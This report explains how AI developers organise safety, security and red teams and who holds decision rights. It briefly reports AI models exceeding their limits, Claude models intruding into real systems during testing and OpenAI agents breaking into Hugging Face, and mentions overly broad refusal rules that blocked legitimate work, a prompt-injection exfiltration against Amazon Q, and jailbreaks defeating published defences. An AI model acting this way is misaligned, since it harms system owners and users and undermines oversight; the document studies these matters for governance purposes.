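# How AI developers organise their safety and security teams, and whether they need dedicated red teams

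## What do the safety and security teams at an AI developer do?

A large AI developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind trains general-purpose models and sells access to them, mostly through chat products and programming interfaces. Its safety teams study what the models can do and work to reduce the harm they could cause, whether through their own behaviour or through how people use them. Its security teams protect the company's systems, data and model weights from intruders. The weights are the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission. Since 2026, security teams have also had to contain the company's own agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by operating software themselves.

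In *AI Safety Part I*, a lecture for Stanford students, Stamos (2026) divides safety work into five stages. Staff write principles for the model's behaviour, train the model to follow them, test it adversarially, add safeguards for release and monitor its use afterwards. They then use what they learn from monitoring in further training. Stamos says every major developer follows some version of this sequence.

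### One model, from training to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example because the company published several notices about it in the preceding weeks.

Alignment researchers, who start earliest, try to make a model pursue the goals its designers intend. Much of their work is training. In one common method, human raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict the raters' preferences, and further training pushes the main model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Alignment researchers also look for misbehaviour before customers encounter it. A method published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in March 2026 searches for kinds of user request that reliably make a model act out of character.

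Information security staff protect the computers used for this work. The *Issue Brief* on foundational practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, covers encrypting the model weights, giving each employee only the access their job needs, requiring two administrators to act together on critical operations, watching for insiders who misuse their access, and testing the plan for responding to a break-in.

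Dangerous-capability evaluators measure whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, write new exploits for software flaws, or copy itself and resist shutdown. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in early August, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. The company confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

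That rating had consequences because OpenAI has a frontier safety framework, the usual term for a developer's published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, quotes the rules in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model at OpenAI's "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" needs them while it is still in development. The evaluators' result therefore also affected training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training had become more urgent because of Astra's preliminary results and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

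Safeguards engineers build systems meant to stop people from using a capable model to do harm. They run classifiers, small models that flag forbidden requests and answers, and limit how fast an account can send queries. After release, misuse monitors watch for suspicious patterns. According to Stamos, up to 16% of the computing power OpenAI uses to answer users goes to a model that checks the answers. He adds that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both relaxed overly broad restrictions on weapons-related topics after finding that they blocked legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers and warned that its safeguards might flag innocent activity.

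Product security staff protect the software around the model, such as the app, the programming interface and the connections to email and documents. A company may also train a member of each product team, known as a security champion, to handle the team's everyday security questions. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical flaw, which can be fixed without judging whether the model itself is dangerous. A researcher showed that instructions hidden in text could make Amazon's business assistant Q produce a web link that sent the chat history to an attacker when a user clicked it.

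Risk governance staff maintain the framework, gather evidence from the teams described above and prepare the decision for those authorised to make it. The paperwork can be long; Anthropic's August 2026 risk report ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Policy staff deal with governments and argue for rules that would bind the whole industry.

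### How safety differs from security

Safety and security developed as separate professions. Qi and colleagues distinguish them by what each protects: safety work prevents harm that a system might do to the world, while security work protects the system from people who want to exploit it. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, instead divide them by intent, using an example from computer networking. Alice sends Bob a message *m*. Noise on the line may garble it, so she attaches a checksum, S = CRC(*m*), which Bob recomputes and compares. This catches accidental errors but doesn't stop Eve, an eavesdropper, from altering the message and computing a fresh checksum. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs S = MAC(*m*, *k*), a code that nobody can produce without the secret key *k*.

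Safety and security staff think differently because safety staff deal with accidents and security staff deal with attackers. Accidents have reasonably stable frequencies, so safety staff can gather a large sample of failures, estimate probabilities and reduce the average loss. Attackers look for rare failures, and Qi and colleagues observe that a fault that occurs by accident once in a million times may occur every time for someone who controls the conditions. Security staff therefore try to limit the worst loss an adversary could inflict. They often write off a defence if a single adaptive attack gets through, even if the defence prevents a good deal of accidental harm. Stamos cites a 2025 result in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to bypass its restrictions, and got past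 most of them more than 90% of the time.

The two teams also need people with different training. Safety work often requires an understanding of how a technology harms society, while security work requires practice in modelling attacks and the ability to think like an attacker. The teams can disagree about whether an event matters. If a jailbroken model gives useless instructions for a bomb, a safety researcher may see little practical hazard, while a security researcher sees a failed guardrail and expects the same failure to be serious once the model is more capable.

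Confusing safety with security causes practical problems, as the history of medical devices suggests. Manufacturers already had a risk-management regime for safety, but the US Food and Drug Administration still had to issue separate guidance in 2014 to make them consider cybersecurity. Qi and colleagues found a similar imbalance in AI. In one of Meta's 2023 reports on its Llama models, the word "safety" occurs 299 times and "security" only five times, never in reference to attacks on the model.

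Lin and colleagues' division by intent puts misaligned objectives under safety and malicious attackers under security. This works well as long as every attacker is a person. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for testing, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models could reach the internet because an outside tester's environment was misconfigured. These were intrusions for whoever ran the systems, but no person had planned them. The misconfiguration was a security problem, but Anthropic later assessed the models' behaviour as misalignment that its pre-release audits had failed to reveal. OpenAI likewise told Axios that its extra work on Astra addressed both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

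A company should probably still employ both safety and security specialists, because their skills differ, but it can no longer assume that each incident will clearly belong to one group or the other. Chris Sestito, head of the AI security company HiddenLayer, warned against overly rigid definitions in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), well before models were breaking into systems on their own.

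### Tests and mock attacks

An evaluation is a repeatable test that measures a known capability or behaviour of a model. After its incidents, Anthropic added one, a hacking exercise designed so that a model can solve it only by going outside the permitted scope. Staff can run the same exercise on every later model and compare the results.

The other terms come from cybersecurity, and the threat of someone stealing the model weights can illustrate them all. In a penetration test, authorised testers mimic real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network, according to the University at Albany's glossary (2019). A developer might ask testers to try every route past the login on the server that stores the weights, and to list the gaps they find.

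A red team attacks its own organisation's systems, models or plans to find weaknesses before real attackers do. *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes such a group as emulating an adversary. The developer would give the team a goal, such as copying a model's weights, and let it choose the method. The team might phone the help desk to have an engineer's password reset instead of attacking the server's login.

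The blue team detects and responds to attacks, including those by the red team. In this case, its members would notice the odd login and cut it off before the copy finished. NIST adds a neutral white team that referees the exercise. In purple teaming, the red and blue teams work together and share what they find as they go. For example, the red team replays the stolen login, the blue team sees that no alarm went off, and they adjust the alarm and try again until the alarm works. A finding is any weakness that a test or mock attack reveals and that someone must then fix or accept.

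Developers also use the term "red teaming" for attacks on models. Stamos mentions that more than 50 outside experts, in fields from biology to disinformation, probed GPT-4 for OpenAI before its launch. The work resembles evaluation, except that red teamers are supposed to find problems the developer wasn't already planning to measure.

### Who hears of a problem and who decides

If an evaluator discovers that a new model gives a novice too much help with a pathogen, her reporting line determines who hears of it and in what order. A reporting line is the chain of managers from a team up to the chief executive or the board. For security staff, it normally includes the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for security. Few problems involve only one reporting line, and Anthropic acknowledges in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that many of its safety goals need people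 to coordinate "across reporting lines".

A decision right is the authority to approve, delay or stop something. Being told about a problem does not give someone this authority, and neither does giving advice, even if colleagues take it seriously. A launch gate is a point at which a model or product cannot go ahead until named people have approved it. The evaluator's manager holds a decision right if his approval is required at the gate, but not if he can only write a memo to the person who approves the launch.

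The risk owner is the person answerable for a given risk and for acting on findings about it. A case from Anthropic suggests why a company would want one. Its classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations with the models for eleven months, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) lists some ways gaps like this can arise: nobody is responsible for the risk, two teams each assume the other has it covered, or the responsible person lacks the time or knowledge to manage it. Naming an owner deals with the first two causes but does little about the third.

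### The three lines model

Banks and many other listed companies arrange these roles by the three lines model, which separates the people who take a risk, those who oversee it and those who audit both groups. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international body for internal auditors, publishes the model as one of its *Statements of Position* and last revised it in July 2026.

A research group may need to switch off a new model's safeguards to test whether it can break into a practice network. As the first line, the group runs the test and owns the risk. The second line, a risk office, sets limits such as no internet connection, a named person monitoring the test, and an automatic stop after six hours. It helps the researchers meet those limits and challenges them when they take shortcuts. The third line, an internal auditor, examines the work of both, including whether the researchers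 kept the connection closed and whether the risk office's limits would have contained the model if they had not. Internal audit reports to the board on whether risk controls work, so the auditor does not answer to the managers who wanted the test. The board may also hear from outsiders, including embedded assessors, who are evaluators with continuing access to a developer's internal systems and staff.

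AI developers' teams fit this scheme awkwardly. Schuett places a legal team in the second line if it only supports and advises, and in the first if it is responsible for compliance. By the same reasoning, a safety team that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests does first-line work, even if its members feel independent, and a safety team that reviews other people's tests does second-line work. One team may well do both. *New lines*, from the Chartered IIA, the British and Irish institute, accepts such mixtures because the model concerns roles and relationships and does not prescribe a structure. Schuett was warier. He wrote that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely thought of themselves as risk managers, and that companies should generally avoid giving them the second line's duties.

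In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisations followed the scheme, but Schuett could find no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics say that overseers may be too close to the people who earn the money, may lack the skill to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show. These objections are especially serious when the first line consists of researchers who understand the model better than anyone else at the company. The scheme is still useful as a set of questions about who runs a risk, who limits it and who checks.

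### Why titles are poor evidence

Developers use different names for the same work. METR's comparison covers twelve companies' published rules for dangerous capabilities, which have names such as Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework, AGI Readiness Policy and Risk Management Framework. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability, and eleven describe security for model weights. Team names vary too. Anthropic calls the prevention of dangerous use "safeguards", while Stamos, who approaches it from the perspective of social media platforms, calls much the same work "trust and safety". He also uses "AI safety" for every effort to prevent harm from AI, but some of the specialists he describes reserve the term for the danger of losing control of a very capable model.

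Staff also change roles without changing job titles. After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic seconded 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Counting job titles to measure the company's security effort would have missed them. Better evidence is what a team does each week, which findings reach it, and whether it can delay a launch.

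## Where do the teams sit at each large developer?

Safety researchers at large AI developers usually work on the research side of the company, while security staff usually work under an engineering or operations executive. The two groups therefore tend to share a manager only at the top of the company or one level below. Developers seldom publish organisation charts, so outsiders have to infer reporting lines from announcements, policies, job postings and press reports, which sometimes contradict one another. Anthropic has released enough of this material to show its structure in fairly good detail. Information about Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon is less complete and mostly dates from 2023 to 2025, so some of the people named have probably changed jobs.

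### Anthropic

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sorts the company's preparations into security, safeguards, alignment and policy, but its departments do not match these four categories exactly.

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, has led alignment science at Anthropic since 2024, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026), published in April. Andrea Vallone, a senior safety researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic's alignment team, reports to him, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. In September, however, Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, described Evan Hubinger as the alignment science lead. Hubinger may have succeeded Leike, or both may hold the title. It is also unclear who manages the alignment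 lead. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, seems most likely, but that is a guess from his title. Chris Olah, a co-founder, heads a separate group for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

Some alignment work happens much closer to the training of new models. In its August account of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic mentioned an alignment training team, as well as environment quality and monitoring teams that check the tasks models practise on. By spring the company was producing these tasks faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month while those teams rebuilt the system and the tasks' owners repaired them. Regardless of formal reporting lines, safety staff in these teams work daily with the people training the model.

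Anthropic's Safeguards organisation handles how customers use its models. It builds deployment infrastructure, implements safety mechanisms and maintains usage policies, as Anthropic explained when it introduced a smaller Safeguards Research Team to work alongside the organisation. The Safeguards team also tests models with outside experts on a range of policy topics, according to Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments.

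The research team's work overlaps with alignment. Under Mrinank Sharma, it studied misuse, misalignment and chatbots' tendency to flatter users, according to Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry*. Sharma left in February 2026, about a year after the team began. In his farewell post, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, he wrote that staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He ran one research team alongside a larger operational organisation, so the headlines that called him Anthropic's safety chief overstated his position. It is unclear who succeeded him and whom the wider Safeguards organisation reports to.

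#### The Frontier Red Team

Logan Graham has headed Anthropic's Frontier Red Team since November 2022, according to the biography he supplied to the U.S. Congress (2025). The team investigates the limits of what models can do in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous operation. In March 2026 Anthropic formed the Anthropic Institute by combining the team with two groups that study the social and economic effects of AI. Co-founder Jack Clark leads the Institute, with the new title of head of public benefit. The Institute started with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*, so the red team must have been smaller.

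The same announcement put public policy in a separate team under Sarah Heck. Yet a job advertisement still online in May, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, placed the red team "within Anthropic's Policy organization". The advertisement may have kept its old wording, and the announcement is better evidence because its purpose was to explain the new structure. Anthropic has also appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, as its first chief global affairs officer, with responsibility for policy. It is unclear whether the Institute, including the red team, now comes under him.

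On either account, the Frontier Red Team works outside the groups that train and sell models, which should give it some independence. Unlike an ordinary red team, it does much of its work for audiences outside the company. Anthropic's team page, *Frontier Red Team*, describes the mission as producing evidence of emerging risks and prototyping defences, with decision-makers in government and industry among the intended audience. In one project, the team used Claude to search Firefox's code for vulnerabilities and then tested whether the model could exploit them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Graham's biography also describes his job as "evaluating and enhancing" advanced capabilities, so the team's head has helped improve the abilities that the team measures.

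Anthropic has other red teamers who test its own defences. In July 2026 it advertised for a *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026), a post outside the Frontier Red Team. These engineers belong to the organisation whose safeguards they attack, so they presumably know the system well and can get flaws fixed quickly, but they have less independence than Graham's team. Anthropic also plans to make its internal red teaming good enough to find more potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

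#### Security

Vitaly Gudanets, previously head of security at Netflix, became Anthropic's CISO in September 2025. The Stack reported that his predecessor, Jason Clinton, stayed on as deputy. According to Clinton's IT Revolution profile, the work covers detecting and responding to intrusions, compliance, physical security, security engineering and the company's own IT.

The security team's place in the company is clearer than the alignment group's. When Rahul Patil joined as chief technology officer in October 2025, Anthropic announced that he would oversee engineering across product, compute, infrastructure, inference, data science and security. According to Observer, Patil works under Daniela Amodei, the president, who runs core operations. Gudanets therefore probably reports to Patil, although the announcement did not name Gudanets as one of his direct reports.

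A CISO in that position depends on an executive who also has to deliver products and computing capacity, both of which security work can delay. Under this arrangement, Anthropic's security team still directed a company-wide effort to strengthen defences in April 2026. The effort took precedence over research where necessary. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, while product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

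That was a temporary mobilisation, but Anthropic repeated it on a smaller scale later in the year. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from model training and inference, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. Where these people now sit in the organisation depends on whether they also changed managers. If they still report to the heads of training, Anthropic has lent staff to its safety and security teams without enlarging them.

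#### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires the company to keep one member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying it out. The officer interprets the policy, checks that this work has enough resources, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy and receives reports of possible breaches. The officer also approves relevant decisions on developing and deploying models.

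The policy does not name the officer or the officer's manager. Its rules on complaints suggest a senior position, because staff must be able to take a complaint to at least one executive who does not report to the officer, which would be unnecessary if no executives did. If the complaint concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The officer and the chief executive jointly propose changes to the policy. The board then approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect a majority of directors.

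According to Observer, Kaplan has held the post since 2024 while also serving as chief science officer. He understands the models and has the standing to be heard, which an outside compliance manager might lack. But he also helps lead the research whose risks he must judge. In the three lines model, he belongs to both the first line and the second. A separate officer would remove that conflict but would have less technical knowledge.

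Observer also says that Anthropic Labs, a unit for experimental products under Mike Krieger and Ben Mann, oversees the controlled rollout and governance of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. If this is accurate, a product unit was managing access to one of the company's most hazardous models. The policy would still have required the officer's approval for relevant deployment decisions, but people whose main job was to develop products could have made the day-to-day judgements about customers.

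Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carried a Reuters report on the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares. Under the scaling policy, the board receives quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches. It is unclear whether the CISO or the alignment lead can take a concern to the committee without going through management.

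### Google and Google DeepMind

Google divides the work between Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, and a company-wide security organisation. In 2024 Anca Dragan led DeepMind's AI Safety and Alignment organisation, which worked on both distant risks and the next product release. One of its groups studied the alignment of future systems and ran dangerous-capability evaluations for Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Another, Gemini Safety, trained current models to behave safely. It is less clear who managed Dragan, but Demis Hassabis runs DeepMind and reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive.

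Two councils bring together people from different parts of DeepMind. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. In 2025 its chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led responsibility work. The AGI Safety Council, led that year by co-founder Shane Legg, considers extreme risks from AI with broadly human-level abilities and recommends safety measures. Researchers can take concerns to a council as well as to their manager, but council members have managers too, so a council's independence depends partly on who sits on it.

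Google's central security engineers protect the infrastructure that DeepMind shares with the rest of the company. Royal Hansen led privacy, safety and security engineering at Google in 2025. The "safety" in his title referred to protecting Google's users, which is a different job from Dragan's. DeepMind also had its own vice-president for security, Four Flynn, so some security decisions could be made close to the researchers. It is unclear how Flynn and Hansen divided responsibility for protecting model weights.

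Google has a separate AI Red Team, which it described publicly in 2023. The team belongs to the security side and works closely with the red teams that attack Google's ordinary systems. This makes it easier to combine an attack on a model with an attack on the software around it, as a real intruder might. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team came from a research and policy background rather than a security one.

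### Microsoft

Microsoft puts much of its responsible AI work outside research. Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, has run the Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules and reviews sensitive uses. The office has been part of the company's legal and policy side, under Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. It is closer to the second line in the three lines model than a safety research team is, because its main job is to set limits for products that other teams build.

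Engineers do other parts of the work. Sarah Bird, chief product officer for responsible AI, has led the development of tools such as content filters and tests for product teams. In 2024 Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, co-chaired a Responsible AI Council, which gave the policy and engineering sides a regular meeting. Microsoft has since built up a group under Mustafa Suleyman to train its own advanced models. It is unclear who that group's safety staff report to and how much authority Crampton's office has over them.

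Security at Microsoft has had its own executive vice-president, reporting to chief executive Satya Nadella, since Charlie Bell joined in 2021. Hayete Gallot took over the post in February 2026. Igor Tsyganskiy became CISO, under Bell, at the start of 2024. That year Microsoft also added deputy CISOs for its main engineering divisions, after serious intrusions into its own systems. Crampton's and Tsyganskiy's reporting lines both lead to Nadella and apparently don't meet below him.

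Microsoft has had an AI Red Team since 2018. It tests products built by other parts of the company for both security flaws and harmful output. Among the developers discussed here, it is one of the clearest examples of a red team that works separately from the teams that build the products.

### Meta

Meta reorganises so often that old descriptions of its teams are of little use. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group building generative AI products. In 2025 it gathered its AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, and cut about 600 jobs there that October. Safety staff who work on Meta's models probably come under Wang, but it is unclear who leads safety overall or who that person reports to.

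Guy Rosen has been Meta's CISO since 2022. He previously ran the teams that dealt with harmful content on Facebook and Instagram, so he has led both security and content safety, which most companies keep separate. It is unclear whether he also controls the safety of Meta's models, or how far his responsibilities extend into Wang's laboratories.

For its Llama 3 models, Meta used red teamers with backgrounds in cybersecurity, attacks on machine-learning systems, responsible AI and harmful content. It is unclear whether they were a permanent team with its own manager or a group brought together for one release.

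### Amazon

Amazon is strongest on security, and has long deliberately given its security team direct access to top executives. The CISO of Amazon Web Services, its cloud business, reports to that business's chief executive. Amy Herzog became CISO there in 2025. Steve Schmidt is the chief security officer for all of Amazon.

The people who build Amazon's Nova models work elsewhere. In December 2025 Amazon put them in a new organisation under Peter DeSantis, together with teams for custom chips and quantum computing. Rohit Prasad, who had led the work on general AI, left the company. Amazon has published a frontier safety framework and tests its models adversarially, but it is not established who leads safety under DeSantis or whether Amazon has a red team independent of the model builders. The CISO's direct line to a chief executive is good evidence that security has high standing at Amazon,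 but little evidence of who would hear an evaluator's worries about a model.

### xAI

The evidence is thinnest for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which became part of his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. xAI wrote in a 2025 risk management framework that it intended to name risk owners for areas such as weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but this does not confirm that anyone holds those duties now.

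Older information about xAI's reporting lines is especially unreliable because so many of its founders have left. Half of the twelve had gone by February 2026, according to Eastern Eye, after Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced their departures in the same week. These exits don't prove anything about the quality of xAI's safety work. It is unknown who now leads safety and security, whom they report to, or whether the company has a separate red team.

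### Where the lines meet

Safety teams most often sit within research, though the strength of the evidence varies. DeepMind's safety organisation is part of a research laboratory, and Anthropic's alignment scientists work alongside its other researchers. At OpenAI, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety teams would replace the head of safety. Microsoft instead keeps its central rule-making office with its lawyers and policy staff.

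Security has a more settled place. It belongs to engineering at Anthropic and Google, and has its own senior executive at Microsoft and Amazon. This is probably because security is an older profession. Companies already knew where to put people who protected servers and customer data, and they built AI research groups later or elsewhere. Few would have had reason to put safety and security under one manager while safety staff worried mainly about a model's answers and security staff about intruders.

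The first manager shared by the safety and security teams is therefore very senior. At Anthropic it is probably Dario Amodei, the chief executive, if alignment reports up through Kaplan and security through Daniela Amodei. At Google it is Hassabis for DeepMind's own security staff and probably Pichai for the central organisation. At Microsoft it is Nadella, and at Amazon it is probably Andy Jassy, the chief executive. Suppose an alignment group wants to run an agent without safeguards and the security team objects to the network connection the agent needs. If the two teams cannot agree, the dispute formally goes to someone with very little time for the details. Councils and risk officers can settle some of these disputes earlier if both sides accept their authority.

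The table gives the reporting lines as far as they can be established. "Separate" means apart from the people who build the models. Separate red teams still differ widely in what they attack.

| Developer | Safety lead reports to | Security lead reports to | Separate red team? | Date of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not established for alignment or safeguards | Probably the chief technology officer, who reports to the president | Yes, the Frontier Red Team; Safeguards also has its own red-team post | October 2025 to September 2026 |
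| Google and Google DeepMind | Not established; the team sits within Google DeepMind | Not established; the main organisation sits outside Google DeepMind | Yes, within Google's security organisation | 2023 to 2025 |
| Microsoft | The president, for the Office of Responsible AI | The executive vice-president for security, who reports to the chief executive | Yes | 2024 to February 2026 |
| Meta | Not established; probably within Meta Superintelligence Labs | Not established | Red teamers worked on Llama 3; a permanent team is not established | 2024 to 2025 |
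| Amazon | Not established | The chief executive of Amazon Web Services, for the cloud business | Not established | 2025 |
| xAI | Not established | Not established | Not established | February 2026 |
| OpenAI | An executive over both research and safety | Not established | Not established | July 2026 |

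## Should safety teams sit inside research or apart from it?

OpenAI offers the most evidence on this question because it has tried several arrangements in a short time. Between 2023 and 2026 it set up separate teams for superhuman AI, catastrophic risks and the company's mission. It later closed most of them and put its safety staff under research executives.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

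In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that had four years to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, led it with Jan Leike. The head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down the same month, and OpenAI eventually gave up looking for a successor. By December three teams had replaced his division, according to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Superalignment prepared for superhuman AI, and Preparedness assessed the risks of new models.

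OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, to be used over four years. Researchers need computing power to train and test large models, so the pledge was also a commitment to prioritise the team's work. The team received only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised by Tech Brew in April 2026. The two percentages may not be directly comparable, because OpenAI kept acquiring computing power. If its total had tripled, 20% of the original amount would have been less than 7% of the new total. That might explain part of the gap, but not why the team got the oldest hardware.

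Both leaders left in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research, as Fortune (2024) reported. Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to "shiny products".

AGI Readiness, a smaller team under Miles Brundage, advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AI that could match people at most kinds of work. Brundage resigned in October 2024, saying neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. He also objected to limits on what he could publish. OpenAI moved his team into other departments.

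Sam Altman, the chief executive, had announced another team, Mission Alignment, the month before, with Joshua Achiam as its leader. The team promoted OpenAI's stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes a company description that sounds more technical, about keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". OpenAI closed the team in early 2026, reassigned its seven employees and made Achiam chief futurist. He announced in July that he was leaving.

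Preparedness lasted longer but kept changing leaders. Aleksander Mądry set it up in 2023, and in July 2024 OpenAI gave him another job in research, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 to do hands-on work on health applications. An OpenAI spokesperson said then that several teams now shared the preparedness work, each handling a different part, such as measuring capabilities or designing safeguards. But in February 2026, less than a year later, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead Preparedness, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

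In March 2026, OpenAI put safety under its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and security under its president, Greg Brockman. The Information reported these changes, according to a blog post, Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*. If that is right, safety and security had no shared manager below Altman, the chief executive. Brockman later took charge of OpenAI's products as well, which made the same executive responsible for both security and product delivery.

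The better-known change came in July, when Mark Chen told staff in a memo, obtained by Zeff for Wired, that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain took over from Johannes Heidecke, the departing head of safety systems, on an interim basis under Glaese.

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, describes the July change as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. If safety had already moved to Mark Chen in March, the July change gave safety and research a shared manager one level lower. Glaese could now settle disagreements between them without involving the chief research officer.

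### The dispute over Preparedness

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in other teams had taken over its subjects, including biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI described the change as part of a "streamlining process" before a planned public share sale, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. The report drew particular attention because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face weeks earlier.

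OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson said that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". ETV Bharat published the statement in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). OpenAI gave the same statement to The Next Web, which had carried the original claim in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). The Next Web added the denial, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

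In both accounts, the work continues and different senior people are responsible for different subjects. Engadget referred to "staff cuts", but Constantin found that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

The disagreement is about whether these people still form a team. A team would normally have its own head, a shared budget and a way to produce joint assessments. OpenAI's statement mentioned none of these, although a short press statement might well leave them out. Adnkronos reported that Scandinaro was staying to work mainly on AI systems that improve themselves, which would fit a move from leading all of Preparedness to leading one of its three subjects. OpenAI most likely kept the function and the name but removed the separate unit with its own head. An employee could honestly describe that as either a reorganised team or the end of the team.

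In early August, days after the reported break-up, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra and tightened its controls. Evaluators could evidently still deliver an unwelcome result about cybersecurity. This is weaker evidence about the work on biology, or about whether anyone was considering all three subjects together.

OpenAI does not seem to have reversed the July arrangement. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) relayed a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation. OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, lists no further restructuring between 7 October and 9 November, but this is weak evidence because earlier changes usually became public through journalists or an employee's LinkedIn profile.

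In November OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to internal material, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed this but argued it fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The assessors add an outside check but don't change who manages the safety staff. It is unclear whether Jain's appointment is now permanent. OpenAI's August statement called her head of safety, without the word "interim".

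### The argument for integration

Mark Chen defended the July merger by saying that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". He explained in his memo, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

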